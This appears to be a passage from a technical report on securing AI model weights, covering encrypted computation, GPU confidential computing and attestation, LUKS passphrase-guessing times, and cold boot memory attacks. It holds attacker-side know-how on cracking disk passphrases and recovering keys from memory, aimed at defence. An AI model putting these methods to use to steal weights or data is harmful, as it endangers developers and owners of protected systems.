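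Training normally leaves plaintext weights in the developer's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying these originals after encryption, since they would be an easier target than the encrypted copy.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would let the accelerators compute on the weights without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as computing on the plaintext.

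The textbook version of RSA, an old and well-known cipher, lets a computer multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It encrypts a number m by computing m^e and keeping the remainder after dividing by n, where e and n are public. Multiplying the ciphertexts of a and b and taking the remainder again gives the ciphertext of ab, because a^e · b^e = (ab)^e.

A language model performs many additions and multiplications, and fully homomorphic encryption allows any number of each. Most recent work applying it to language models uses CKKS, a scheme that handles approximate decimal numbers. In a common configuration, one ciphertext can hold up to 32,768 numbers, and each operation acts on all of them at once.

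CKKS is slow mainly because a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the computer has to refresh it with a long calculation called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a setup that allowed 13 multiplications between refreshes. Each refresh took 0.37 seconds on an H100, around a thousand times as long as a multiplication. CKKS also can't compute functions such as exponentials directly, so software has to approximate them with polynomials, which use up many multiplications.

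Most of this research aims to hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, which keeps its weights in plaintext. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* that they don't protect the server's model weights. The speeds they report are still informative, because a system with encrypted weights would very probably be slower.

A language model first processes the prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports some of the latest speeds for the first stage, and *ROSETTA* (2026) gives estimates for the second. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B are open models from Meta with about 8 billion and 70 billion weights. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has about 124 million.

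| Source | Model | What the time covers | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | A 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | A 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | A 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | One generated token (estimate) | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |
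| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One generated token | One H100 | 9 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama-3-70B | One generated token (projected minimum) | H100 speed | 1.6 hours |

The figures for generated tokens aren't directly comparable. *ROSETTA* adds up the measured times of separate parts of the model and leaves out the prompt. By that method GPT-2 takes 1.3 minutes per token, compared with 9 minutes in Kanpak and Unat's test. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole process, including the choice of each token, without decrypting anything in between. Because the chosen token stays encrypted, the server has to process every entry in the vocabulary each time. Their figure for Llama-3-70B counts only the bootstraps, and they never ran that model.

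For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an unencrypted model of similar size to Llama-3-8B, at 22 tokens per second with Transformers and 116 with vLLM. *ROSETTA*'s fastest estimate for Llama-3-8B is about 7,000 times slower than the Transformers speed and 36,000 times slower than the vLLM speed. The hardware was different, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The gap is wider for frontier models. A model with a trillion weights is more than 100 times the size of Llama-3-8B. Many large models save time by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion of its 816 billion. An encrypted computation would lose most of that saving, because the server couldn't tell which weights each token needed and would have to calculate with all of them.

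Memory is another obstacle. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Llama-3-8B under CKKS takes 112 TB, thousands of times the size of the model, because CKKS stores weights in a much bulkier form. They cut this more than a hundredfold by using regular patterns in how CKKS represents plaintext weights. This probably wouldn't work on encrypted weights, because they look random. A CKKS ciphertext is also twice the size of a plaintext.

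Speeds are improving. Jayashankar and colleagues took 43 seconds to process a prompt with Llama-3-8B, about twice as long as You and colleagues' best time. Adding GPUs helps, but You and colleagues got slightly less than a fourfold speed-up from eight. Specialised chips wouldn't close the gap on their own either, because Jayashankar and colleagues' GPU software is already within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest chip design they compared it with, at least on smaller tasks.

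The weights can in principle be encrypted as well. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypted weights and encrypted prompts as the two common set-ups. But if the weights are encrypted, the first layer's output is encrypted too, so every later layer has to multiply ciphertext by ciphertext. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes this as substantially more computationally demanding than other operations on ciphertext. *FAME* (2025) proposes hardware for multiplying two encrypted matrices and notes that earlier hardware designs typically assumed a plaintext model.

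Even if a server could compute quickly on encrypted weights, the developer would still have a key to protect. The model's answers would come out encrypted under the same key as the weights, and some machine would have to decrypt them before a user could read them. If that machine decrypted whatever it received, a thief could send it the encrypted weights, so the developer would have to make sure it decrypted only answers.

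## How confidential computing encrypts memory, and what it costs

Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. The weights are in plaintext inside the TEE, but the isolation is meant to hide them from the operating system, its administrators and the company that owns the hardware.

### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

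The virtual machines on a cloud server run under a program called a hypervisor, and anyone who controls it can read all of their memory. Intel and AMD sell server processors that block this access, using features called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. A circuit inside the processor encrypts data on its way to the machine's private memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never has the key, and a technician who taps the memory chips records only ciphertext.

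The hardware also switches off debugging tools for the TEE, because someone outside could use them to watch the program or change what it does.

A TEE can hold a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. This leaves less software inside that might have bugs, but developers often have to adapt their programs to it. A confidential virtual machine can run existing programs unchanged, but it also contains a complete operating system, which could have bugs too.

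Software inside the TEE works with plaintext, just as programs do on a server with an unlocked disk, so an attacker who gets inside can read the weights. But controlling the host no longer gives an attacker that access.

### Starting a confidential model server

The developer encrypts the weights in advance, puts them in ordinary storage, and configures a key management service to release the key only to specified software. The server then starts as follows, based on a design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with steps added for an Nvidia GPU.

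1. The host launches the TEE from an image that contains the software for running the model. The image holds no secrets, so it doesn't matter if the host reads it. The hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads.
2. The Nvidia driver inside the TEE agrees on a shared key with the GPU's firmware and obtains a signed report from the GPU. Programs can use the GPU only if this report passes a check.
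3. The software in the TEE fetches the encrypted weights through the host.
4. It generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the hashes and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its policy. If they match, it encrypts the weights' data key with the temporary public key and sends back the result.
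6. The software in the TEE recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

The host carries all these messages and could try to substitute its own public key. The key service would detect the substitution because the hardware's signature covers the public key. The host could also copy the reply but couldn't decrypt it, since only the TEE has the matching private key.

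The GPU's report works in a similar way. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing, and the GPU uses it to certify the key that signs its reports. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier checks a report. The verifier sends the GPU a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old report. It then checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. This normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down users' requests.

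Attestation identifies the code in the TEE, but the code could still be unsafe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the developer and the cloud provider to be able to read the source code. Each should also be able to build the program independently and get exactly the same file, because a hacked build system could insert code that leaks the weights. The developer also has to keep the policy up to date. If the policy still accepts an old version with a known flaw, an attacker can launch that version, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

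The key service remains a target for anyone who can edit its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it, and they read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. Such a service is difficult to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the service would have to run continuously to avoid losing the key.

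### What disk encryption still does

Confidential computing depends on encryption at rest. If the developer stored the weights in plaintext, the host could copy the files before they reached the TEE.

Everything that a confidential virtual machine writes to a drive passes through the host, so software inside the machine has to encrypt it first. A developer can encrypt the weight files separately or put them on a volume encrypted with LUKS, which Gu and colleagues name as the usual tool for disks. With LUKS, dm-crypt runs inside the virtual machine, and the volume key and any cached plaintext are in memory that the host can't read. On an ordinary server with the same encryption, an administrator of the host could take both.

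The host can read the image, so the secret that unlocks the volume can't be stored there. The key service has to supply it after attestation.

The host also controls the physical drive and can alter the ciphertext any number of times, so the software in the TEE should check the decrypted files against a signed hash.

### Including the accelerator

The CPU's TEE does not cover the accelerator's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include it.

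One way to protect weights while they are in use is to build a trusted execution environment (TEE) into the accelerator. In the strictest version, the key service releases the key directly to the accelerator and the CPU only passes ciphertext along, so the weights are in plaintext only inside the accelerator. In another version, the CPU and the accelerator each have a TEE. The CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them over. The weights are in plaintext inside both TEEs but encrypted on the connection between them.

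The other way works with accelerators that have no such features. It extends the CPU's TEE to include the accelerator, and the hardware or the hypervisor stops other software from reaching the accelerator. The weights are in plaintext both on the connection and in the accelerator's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

Nvidia uses one TEE for the virtual machine and another for the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU then copies the ciphertext and decrypts it. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine handles all the weights before the GPU receives them and fully controls the GPU's settings. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too.

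### What Nvidia's GPUs encrypt

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation and extended it in Blackwell and then Rubin. The table shows what happens to the weights in each generation. The Hopper and Blackwell entries draw on the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), and the Rubin entries draw on Nvidia's description of Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs.

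| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's own memory | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated, probably not encrypted | Isolated; Nvidia lists encryption only for the connections |
| Most GPUs in one TEE | 8 | 8 | 72 |

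The GPU's own memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks outside requests to read this memory. *CloakLM* (2026) states that the weights are stored there in plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell, because the GPU reads them constantly and encrypting every access would slow it down too much.

Other sources disagree about Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a close relative of the B200, adds HBM encryption, but no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode for testing. Nvidia's release notes mention a Blackwell mode that encrypts traffic to "external video memory". That probably refers to cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package, and it may explain part of the disagreement. A developer planning for the worst should assume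 that anyone with physical access to the HBM can read the weights in it. According to Gu and colleagues, getting that access would mean opening the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

### What the design leaves out

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, a thief who copies weights from the disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools. It excludes the following:

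- a malicious image from the company that supplies the model
- vulnerable inference code (the software that runs the model) inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing
- physical attack
- denial of service, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

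Vulnerable inference code is probably the most serious of these for a frontier developer. Programs that serve models are large and constantly process text from strangers. A hacker who takes one over is inside the TEE and can read the weights, much as they could on a server with only disk encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend putting as little software as possible in the image and giving the TEE a single, narrow connection to the outside, which would also make it harder to send out terabytes of data.

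Nvidia's documents differ on physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing protects against basic ones, such as a device that records traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and exclude only sophisticated ones. Nvidia's threat model excludes all physical attacks. That is the safer reading, because researchers have extracted secrets from several TEEs in the laboratory.

Administrators can get around memory encryption without breaking it. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops software across large groups of machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine with full rights. Their system releases keys only to the attested application and disables the functions that copy the application's memory. Nvidia offers a "confidential bare metal"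 version, in which an AI company operates and verifies a dedicated server itself. This keeps the infrastructure provider out, but the AI company still has to guard against its own staff.

Most of the firmware is closed, so outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's design. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, white papers and intercepted communications between the driver and a single H100. They reported the security problems they found to Nvidia.

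### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a developer's closed model on their own servers, where the developer can normally rely only on a contract to protect the weights. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Under the standard, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed.

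The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU, and the GPU if the conditions require it, then sign a statement that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for encrypting the reply. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure the statement is fresh, and encrypts the weights' key for that machine only. The developer can withdraw access later, presumably by refusing the next request for the key, but this wouldn't recover weights that somebody had already extracted.

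OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The demonstration that anyone can download is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the protected software as one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite's 91 checks all pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. They show that the code follows the protocol, and a developer would have to test the hardware separately.

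The standard also can't detect when an attacker is using a signing key extracted from a chip, because the signatures would be valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites published research on such attacks.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, give the most detailed measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each test on one server with eight B200s, with protection on and off, using the same disks, GPUs and model. They didn't test whether the protection works. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a similar comparison on the newer B300, and Schambach and colleagues tested an H200.

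| Source | Hardware | Model and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
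| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model and prompts, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 128-token prompts and answers, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–63% |

The GPU's own arithmetic is practically as fast as without protection. The losses come from communication, first of all between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU sends each piece of work to the GPU over an encrypted channel, and Asad and Grunseid found that this takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. When vLLM ran a 9-billion-parameter model, the CPU did this about 185 times for each round of tokens. A round took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, so the server produced a third fewer tokens per second.

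Software can avoid most of this by recording a long series of instructions and having the GPU replay them as one. In a simplified test without a real model, confidential mode made each round take 2.41 times as long without recording and 1.04 times as long with it. Standard software also leaves the GPU idle in confidential mode while the CPU copies back each new token, which accounts for the 34–39% loss in the first row. Moving the copying to a separate thread removed nearly all of that loss.

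This probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Schambach and colleagues used server software from January 2025 and a small model with short tasks, so the fixed delays took up a large share of each round. Their performance loss shrank as they processed more requests together, as expected with a fixed delay.

Encryption slows large models in a way that better software can't fix. GPUs that share a model exchange partial results at every layer, and encrypting that traffic reduces bandwidth by 10–18%. Most of the delay occurs while the GPUs process the prompt. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, so in one series of tests the performance loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the loss and kept 94% of the speed.

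Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but the average loss across the 14 settings it published is about 3.9%, so a typical figure would be closer to 96%. Nvidia says it also measured the delay before the first token, but its results table leaves that out. The omission matters because Asad and Grunseid found that most of the multi-GPU slowdown was in prompt processing, which happens before the first token.

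Loading a model onto a protected GPU is far slower. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second from the CPU to a protected GPU, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. Filling the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 would take up to 52 seconds instead of less than four. The delay occurs only when the model starts, and a server can load several GPUs at once because each has its own encrypted session.

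Confidential computing slows training more than it slows answering requests. With models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs, each training step took 11–13% longer in the best configurations, entirely because traffic between the GPUs was encrypted.

None of these studies ran a model with a trillion parameters. Eight B200s have less than 1.5 TB of usable memory, so a 2 TB model has to span more than one server. On Blackwell, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to go through the CPUs on both sides. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make some set-ups harder but didn't measure it. Vera Rubin's 72-GPU TEE would hold such a model in a single rack, and Nvidia promises near-normal speed.

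Engineers also lose the GPU's detailed timers and performance counters, which confidential mode disables because an attacker could use them as a side channel. Nvidia provides a development mode that turns the counters back on. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in that mode, so a key service can refuse to send it the key that decrypts the weights.

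## Tests of copied and stolen encrypted disks

A thief with a locked disk can copy it to their own computers and try passphrases there. The total computation needed is the number of guesses multiplied by the computation per guess. The owner can increase the number of guesses needed by choosing a harder-to-guess passphrase, and the computation per guess by using a slower key-derivation function.

### How long guessing takes

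A million passphrase guesses per second is a fast assumed rate for an attack on LUKS. With PBKDF2, the older key-derivation function, cryptsetup usually makes each guess take two seconds on the owner's computer. A graphics card a thousand times faster would make 500 guesses per second, so the attacker would need 2,000 cards to reach the assumed rate.

Some police forces may have that much hardware. *On the security of the Linux disk encryption LUKS* (2023), by dys2p, a German group that writes about computer security, quotes the security researcher Mikko Hyppönen describing a decryption system in The Hague that needs its own power station and tests millions of passwords per second. Hyppönen doesn't say what type of file this speed is for, so the system could be much slower on LUKS.

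Eight random lowercase letters allow 26^8 combinations, or about 2.1 × 10^11. On average the attacker finds the right one halfway through, after 1.04 × 10^11 guesses, which takes 29 hours. Six words chosen by dice from a list of 7,776 allow 7,776^6 combinations, or 2.2 × 10^23, and take about 3.5 billion years. (The list has that length because five dice can land in 6^5 = 7,776 ways.)

dys2p also worked out a far more extreme case. In 2023 all the computers that mine Bitcoin together calculated about 3 × 10^20 hashes per second, and PBKDF2 consists of repeated hashing. If someone could use all of that computing power on a LUKS volume with 100,000 rounds of PBKDF2, they could make 3 × 10^15 guesses per second. The last column of the table uses this rate.

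| Secret | Possible values | Average time at a million guesses per second (assumed) | Average time with the whole Bitcoin network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random lowercase letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 29 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 5 random words | 2.8 × 10^19 | 450,000 years | 1.3 hours |
| 14 random lowercase letters | 6.5 × 10^19 | 1 million years | 3 hours |
| 6 random words | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 billion years | 14 months |
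| Random 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10^77 | 2 × 10^63 years | 6 × 10^53 years |

Volumes set up on modern computers usually have far more than 100,000 rounds. Brož published an example header with 1,774,240 rounds, which would make each guess take about 18 times as much computation as 100,000 rounds. At that setting, a passphrase of 14 random letters would last a little over two days against the Bitcoin network. One more random word in a passphrase would multiply the time by 7,776.

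Guessing the 256-bit volume key of a LUKS volume is infeasible at any speed. The header also holds a digest of that key, which LUKS2 still computes with PBKDF2, but the digest doesn't make passphrases easier to guess. To test a passphrase against it, the attacker first has to run the keyslot's slow key-derivation function.

These times apply only to secrets that a machine or dice picked at random. dys2p gives the example of IgtBa11peN!, which looks random but consists of the first letters of a sentence about going to bed at 11pm. Hyppönen writes that investigators' software tries every word from a suspect's other files as a password, forwards and backwards, including words from deleted files. He says this works surprisingly often. A thief who had also copied a developer's internal documents could use them in the same way to guess passphrases that its engineers chose.

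### How much Argon2 slows an attacker

Argon2's need for memory limits how many guesses a graphics card can run at once. Matthew Garrett, a Linux security developer, gives the Nvidia GeForce 4090 as an example in *PSA* (2023). The card has 16,384 processing units but only 24 GB of memory. If each guess needs 1 GB, it can run 24 at a time, about 680 times fewer than if every unit could run one.

The benefit depends on the settings in the header. The same card has room for about 380 guesses at a time with the 64 MiB minimum and six with the 4 GiB maximum.

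Garrett calculated the 680 figure from the card's specifications without timing any guesses, so it is a limit on parallel work rather than a measured slowdown. dys2p estimates, also without a test, that Argon2 makes guessing "several orders of magnitude" harder than PBKDF2 does. As a rough illustration, a 680-fold slowdown would increase the 29 hours for eight random letters to a little over two years, though a thief with more cards could shorten that. The choice of function hardly matters for six random words.

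Garrett first wrote that Argon2i, the variant LUKS2 originally used, didn't need much memory. After readers objected, he corrected himself, writing that it does need a lot of memory but wasn't designed to resist graphics cards. He and dys2p both recommend Argon2id.

Many volumes still use the older function, PBKDF2. cryptsetup made LUKS2 the default format in 2019 and Argon2id the default function in 2021, but upgrading Linux doesn't change an existing volume. dys2p checked the installers of common Linux versions in spring 2023 and found that Manjaro, openSUSE Leap 15.4 and the privacy-focused system Tails still created LUKS1 volumes with PBKDF2. The oldest volumes are weaker still. dys2p estimates that they may have 20 to 30 times fewer rounds than the 3 million of a recent one.

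Garrett also warns owners to delete the header backup they make before converting a volume, because anyone who finds it can test passphrase guesses with as little computation as before the conversion.

### The French case of 2023

In spring 2023, a report that police had decrypted a LUKS-encrypted computer led some Linux users to doubt the security of LUKS. A man held in Villepinte prison near Paris wrote, in a letter signed Ivan, that investigators had decrypted two of his computers. One ran Windows with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, and the other ran Ubuntu 18 with LUKS. He said the LUKS password had more than 20 characters, including letters, numbers and symbols.

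Garrett advised switching to Argon2id in response to this letter. He noted that Ubuntu 18.04 created LUKS1 volumes, which support only PBKDF2, so the police could have used graphics cards to guess the password. He wrote that if the man had made no mistake in handling his password, this would imply that attackers can now guess even fairly complex passwords.

Fruhwirth, the designer of LUKS, disagreed with Garrett on Reddit. As dys2p recounts, Fruhwirth calculated that a password of 13 random letters and digits, with 3 million rounds of PBKDF2, would take the whole Bitcoin network 77 years to crack, or 10 to 12 years if computing power doubled every two years. Garrett replied that people's passwords are rarely random, and that graphics cards and specialised chips were improving faster than predicted.

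Both could be right, because the calculation assumes a random password and nobody outside the case knows how the man chose his. If he had picked 20 characters at random from a set of 72 letters, digits and symbols, there would be 1.4 × 10^37 possibilities, and even the Bitcoin network, at the rate in the table, would need about 70 trillion years on average to find the right one. So either the password was much more predictable than its length suggests, or the police got in some other way.

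The police had many other possible ways to get in. dys2p notes that the letter doesn't make clear whether the Ubuntu computer was on, asleep or off when they seized it. If it was on or asleep, they could have read the key from its memory. They could also have filmed him typing his password, installed a program that recorded his keystrokes, or found the same password on another device. dys2p concludes that, on the available information, LUKS1 and PBKDF2 can't be solely to blame, but still recommends the upgrade.

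The case is weak evidence against LUKS because it is a second-hand account from one person and the investigators' method isn't public. It does show why a company shouldn't assume that a long passphrase is strong. Other investigators have avoided guessing by seizing a computer while it was unlocked, as police did with the laptop of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

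A thief who can't guess the key could still read the disk if the cipher had a mathematical flaw. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other US agencies wrote the same day that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies are withholding their methods.

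Whether this matters for LUKS depends on the type of cryptography it uses. LUKS relies on AES and hash functions and uses no public-key cryptography. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. Public-key algorithms, such as RSA and those based on elliptic curves, use a pair of keys, one of which the owner can publish. Computers use these algorithms to agree on a secret over the internet and to sign messages.

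Neither the NSA's announcement nor the companies' statement names an algorithm or mentions symmetric ciphers or hash functions. The official sources therefore don't rule out a weakness in AES, but the indirect evidence points to public-key algorithms. The NSA tells organisations to inventory their public-key algorithms, digital signatures and firmware verification mechanisms. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes examples from the NSA's detailed advisory, and all are public-key methods, including several kinds of elliptic curve and outdated versions of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

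The agencies and companies want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the new standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Switching to them would not fix a flawed symmetric cipher, so the recommendation also suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key algorithms.

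Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, so his view is informed, but it is still an inference. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Soghoian also notes that the US standards agency NIST referred only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards, a term people normally use for public-key algorithms.

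Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to improve an attack on AES-128. The attack works only on a simplified version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, where it is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. It also requires the attacker to choose 2^105 inputs and see each one encrypted under the unknown key. A 2 TB volume has about 2^37 blocks, and a thief can't choose any of them. LUKS normally uses AES with 256-bit keys, which has 14 rounds.

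The same researchers report improvements of less than a factor of ten to attacks on the hash function SHA-1. Older LUKS volumes may use SHA-1, but cryptsetup's developers explain in the notes for version 1.7.0 that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash would not be a problem for LUKS. They switched the default to SHA-256 mainly for compatibility.

The December findings could matter more for the systems that deliver keys to servers. In the confidential computing design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key service encrypts the weights' data key with a temporary public key and sends it through the host. If that public-key algorithm is one of the weak ones, a host that recorded the exchange might later recover the data key and decrypt its copy of the weights. An attacker who could forge the hardware's signature could also get the service to release the key to an unprotected machine.

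The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later, and that signature algorithms built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

### Stolen drives, discarded drives and copied snapshots

The evidence strongly suggests that encryption protects a stolen drive with a locked volume, provided that every keyslot holds a random secret. A server might normally unlock with 32 random bytes from a remote machine, but if an administrator has also added a short emergency passphrase, the thief can guess that instead.

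The thief may also find plaintext outside the encrypted volume. Linux sometimes moves data from memory to swap, a part of the drive, and cryptsetup's maintainers warn that confidential data can end up there. A program that holds weights in host memory could leave pieces of them in swap. The maintainers suggest running without swap or encrypting it with a new random key at each boot, so that nobody can read the old contents after the server shuts down.

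Encryption is especially useful for discarded drives, because a failed drive may no longer accept commands to erase it. If the owner encrypted the drive from the start, whoever repairs it or finds it in the rubbish gets only ciphertext. Creating a LUKS volume doesn't erase what was already on the drive, so plaintext weights from an earlier use can remain in areas the new volume hasn't yet overwritten, and even longer in the spare areas of a solid-state drive. It is therefore safer to encrypt a drive before putting any weights on it than to encrypt it later and try to wipe the traces.

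A copied snapshot gives a thief the same ciphertext as a stolen drive, but the owner may never notice the theft. The owner also can't strengthen the passphrases and settings in the copied header afterwards. The thief could guess a weak passphrase on the first day. The thief can also wait for faster computers, but that hardly helps against a strong secret. If guessing speed doubled every two years for 30 years, it would grow about 33,000-fold, and guessing the six random words would still take around 100,000 years.

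When a cloud provider encrypts the snapshot with a random data key, the thief has no passphrase to guess and needs an account with permission to use the key.

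## Experiments that read data from running machines

While a server is running a model, its memory usually holds the 64-byte volume key. A thief who reads that key and takes the drive can decrypt the drive without a passphrase.

### Memory after the power is cut

Ordinary memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to refresh it many times a second. Most security experts used to assume that memory was empty almost as soon as the power went off. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, mostly from Princeton University, tested that assumption on six computers built between 1999 and 2007. They filled the memory with a known pattern, cut the power and later counted how many bits had changed.

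At normal operating temperatures, memory without power took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose all its data. On each of the four machines cooled to −50 °C, an attacker who cut the power for a minute would have recovered 99.9% of the bits. A module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour lost only 0.17% of its bits.

An encryption key can be recovered even if a few of its bits are wrong. To save time, AES software expands its key in advance into a longer series of numbers and keeps them in memory. The numbers depend on each other, so the undamaged ones help to correct the rest. With 10% of the bits wrong, the group's program could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within seconds.

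The researchers then recovered encryption keys from all five disk encryption systems they tried: Microsoft's BitLocker, Apple's FileVault, TrueCrypt, Loop-AES, and dm-crypt with a LUKS volume. After a brief power cut, the program found the LUKS volume's key with no wrong bits. A strong passphrase or a slow key-derivation function made no difference, because both protect the key only while the volume is locked.

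With BitLocker's default settings, even a laptop that had been off for a long time was vulnerable. A TPM supplied the key at start-up, before anyone logged in, so the researchers could switch the laptop on and wait for the key to reach memory. A server that relies on a TPM without a PIN has the same weakness if someone steals the whole machine.

Halderman and colleagues suggested several defences, such as wiping keys after use, fastening the memory modules in place and encrypting memory, but they knew of no simple remedy. Switching a laptop off and guarding it for a minute protects it well. A model server has to keep running, though, and closing its encrypted volume wipes the key but leaves the weights in memory.

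Later processors made this kind of attack harder by mixing data with pseudo-random numbers before writing it to memory, a step originally meant partly to reduce electrical noise. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) examined this scrambling in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, using 2015 Intel desktop processors with DDR4 memory, which was then new. The processors used 4,096 scrambling patterns per memory channel, compared with 16 on earlier DDR3 machines, but the group still recovered the key of an encrypted disk. They argued that processors should use a real cipher instead, and calculated that a fast one would add no delay.

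More recent measurements suggest that the time available to an attacker is short at room temperature. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that after ten seconds without power, an attacker was unlikely to get anything useful from most of the DDR4 and DDR5 PC modules tested. One module needed two minutes, so the company recommends waiting that long before leaving a computer unattended. DDR5 was no better or worse than DDR4. The tests didn't involve the deliberate cooling that worked well in 2008.

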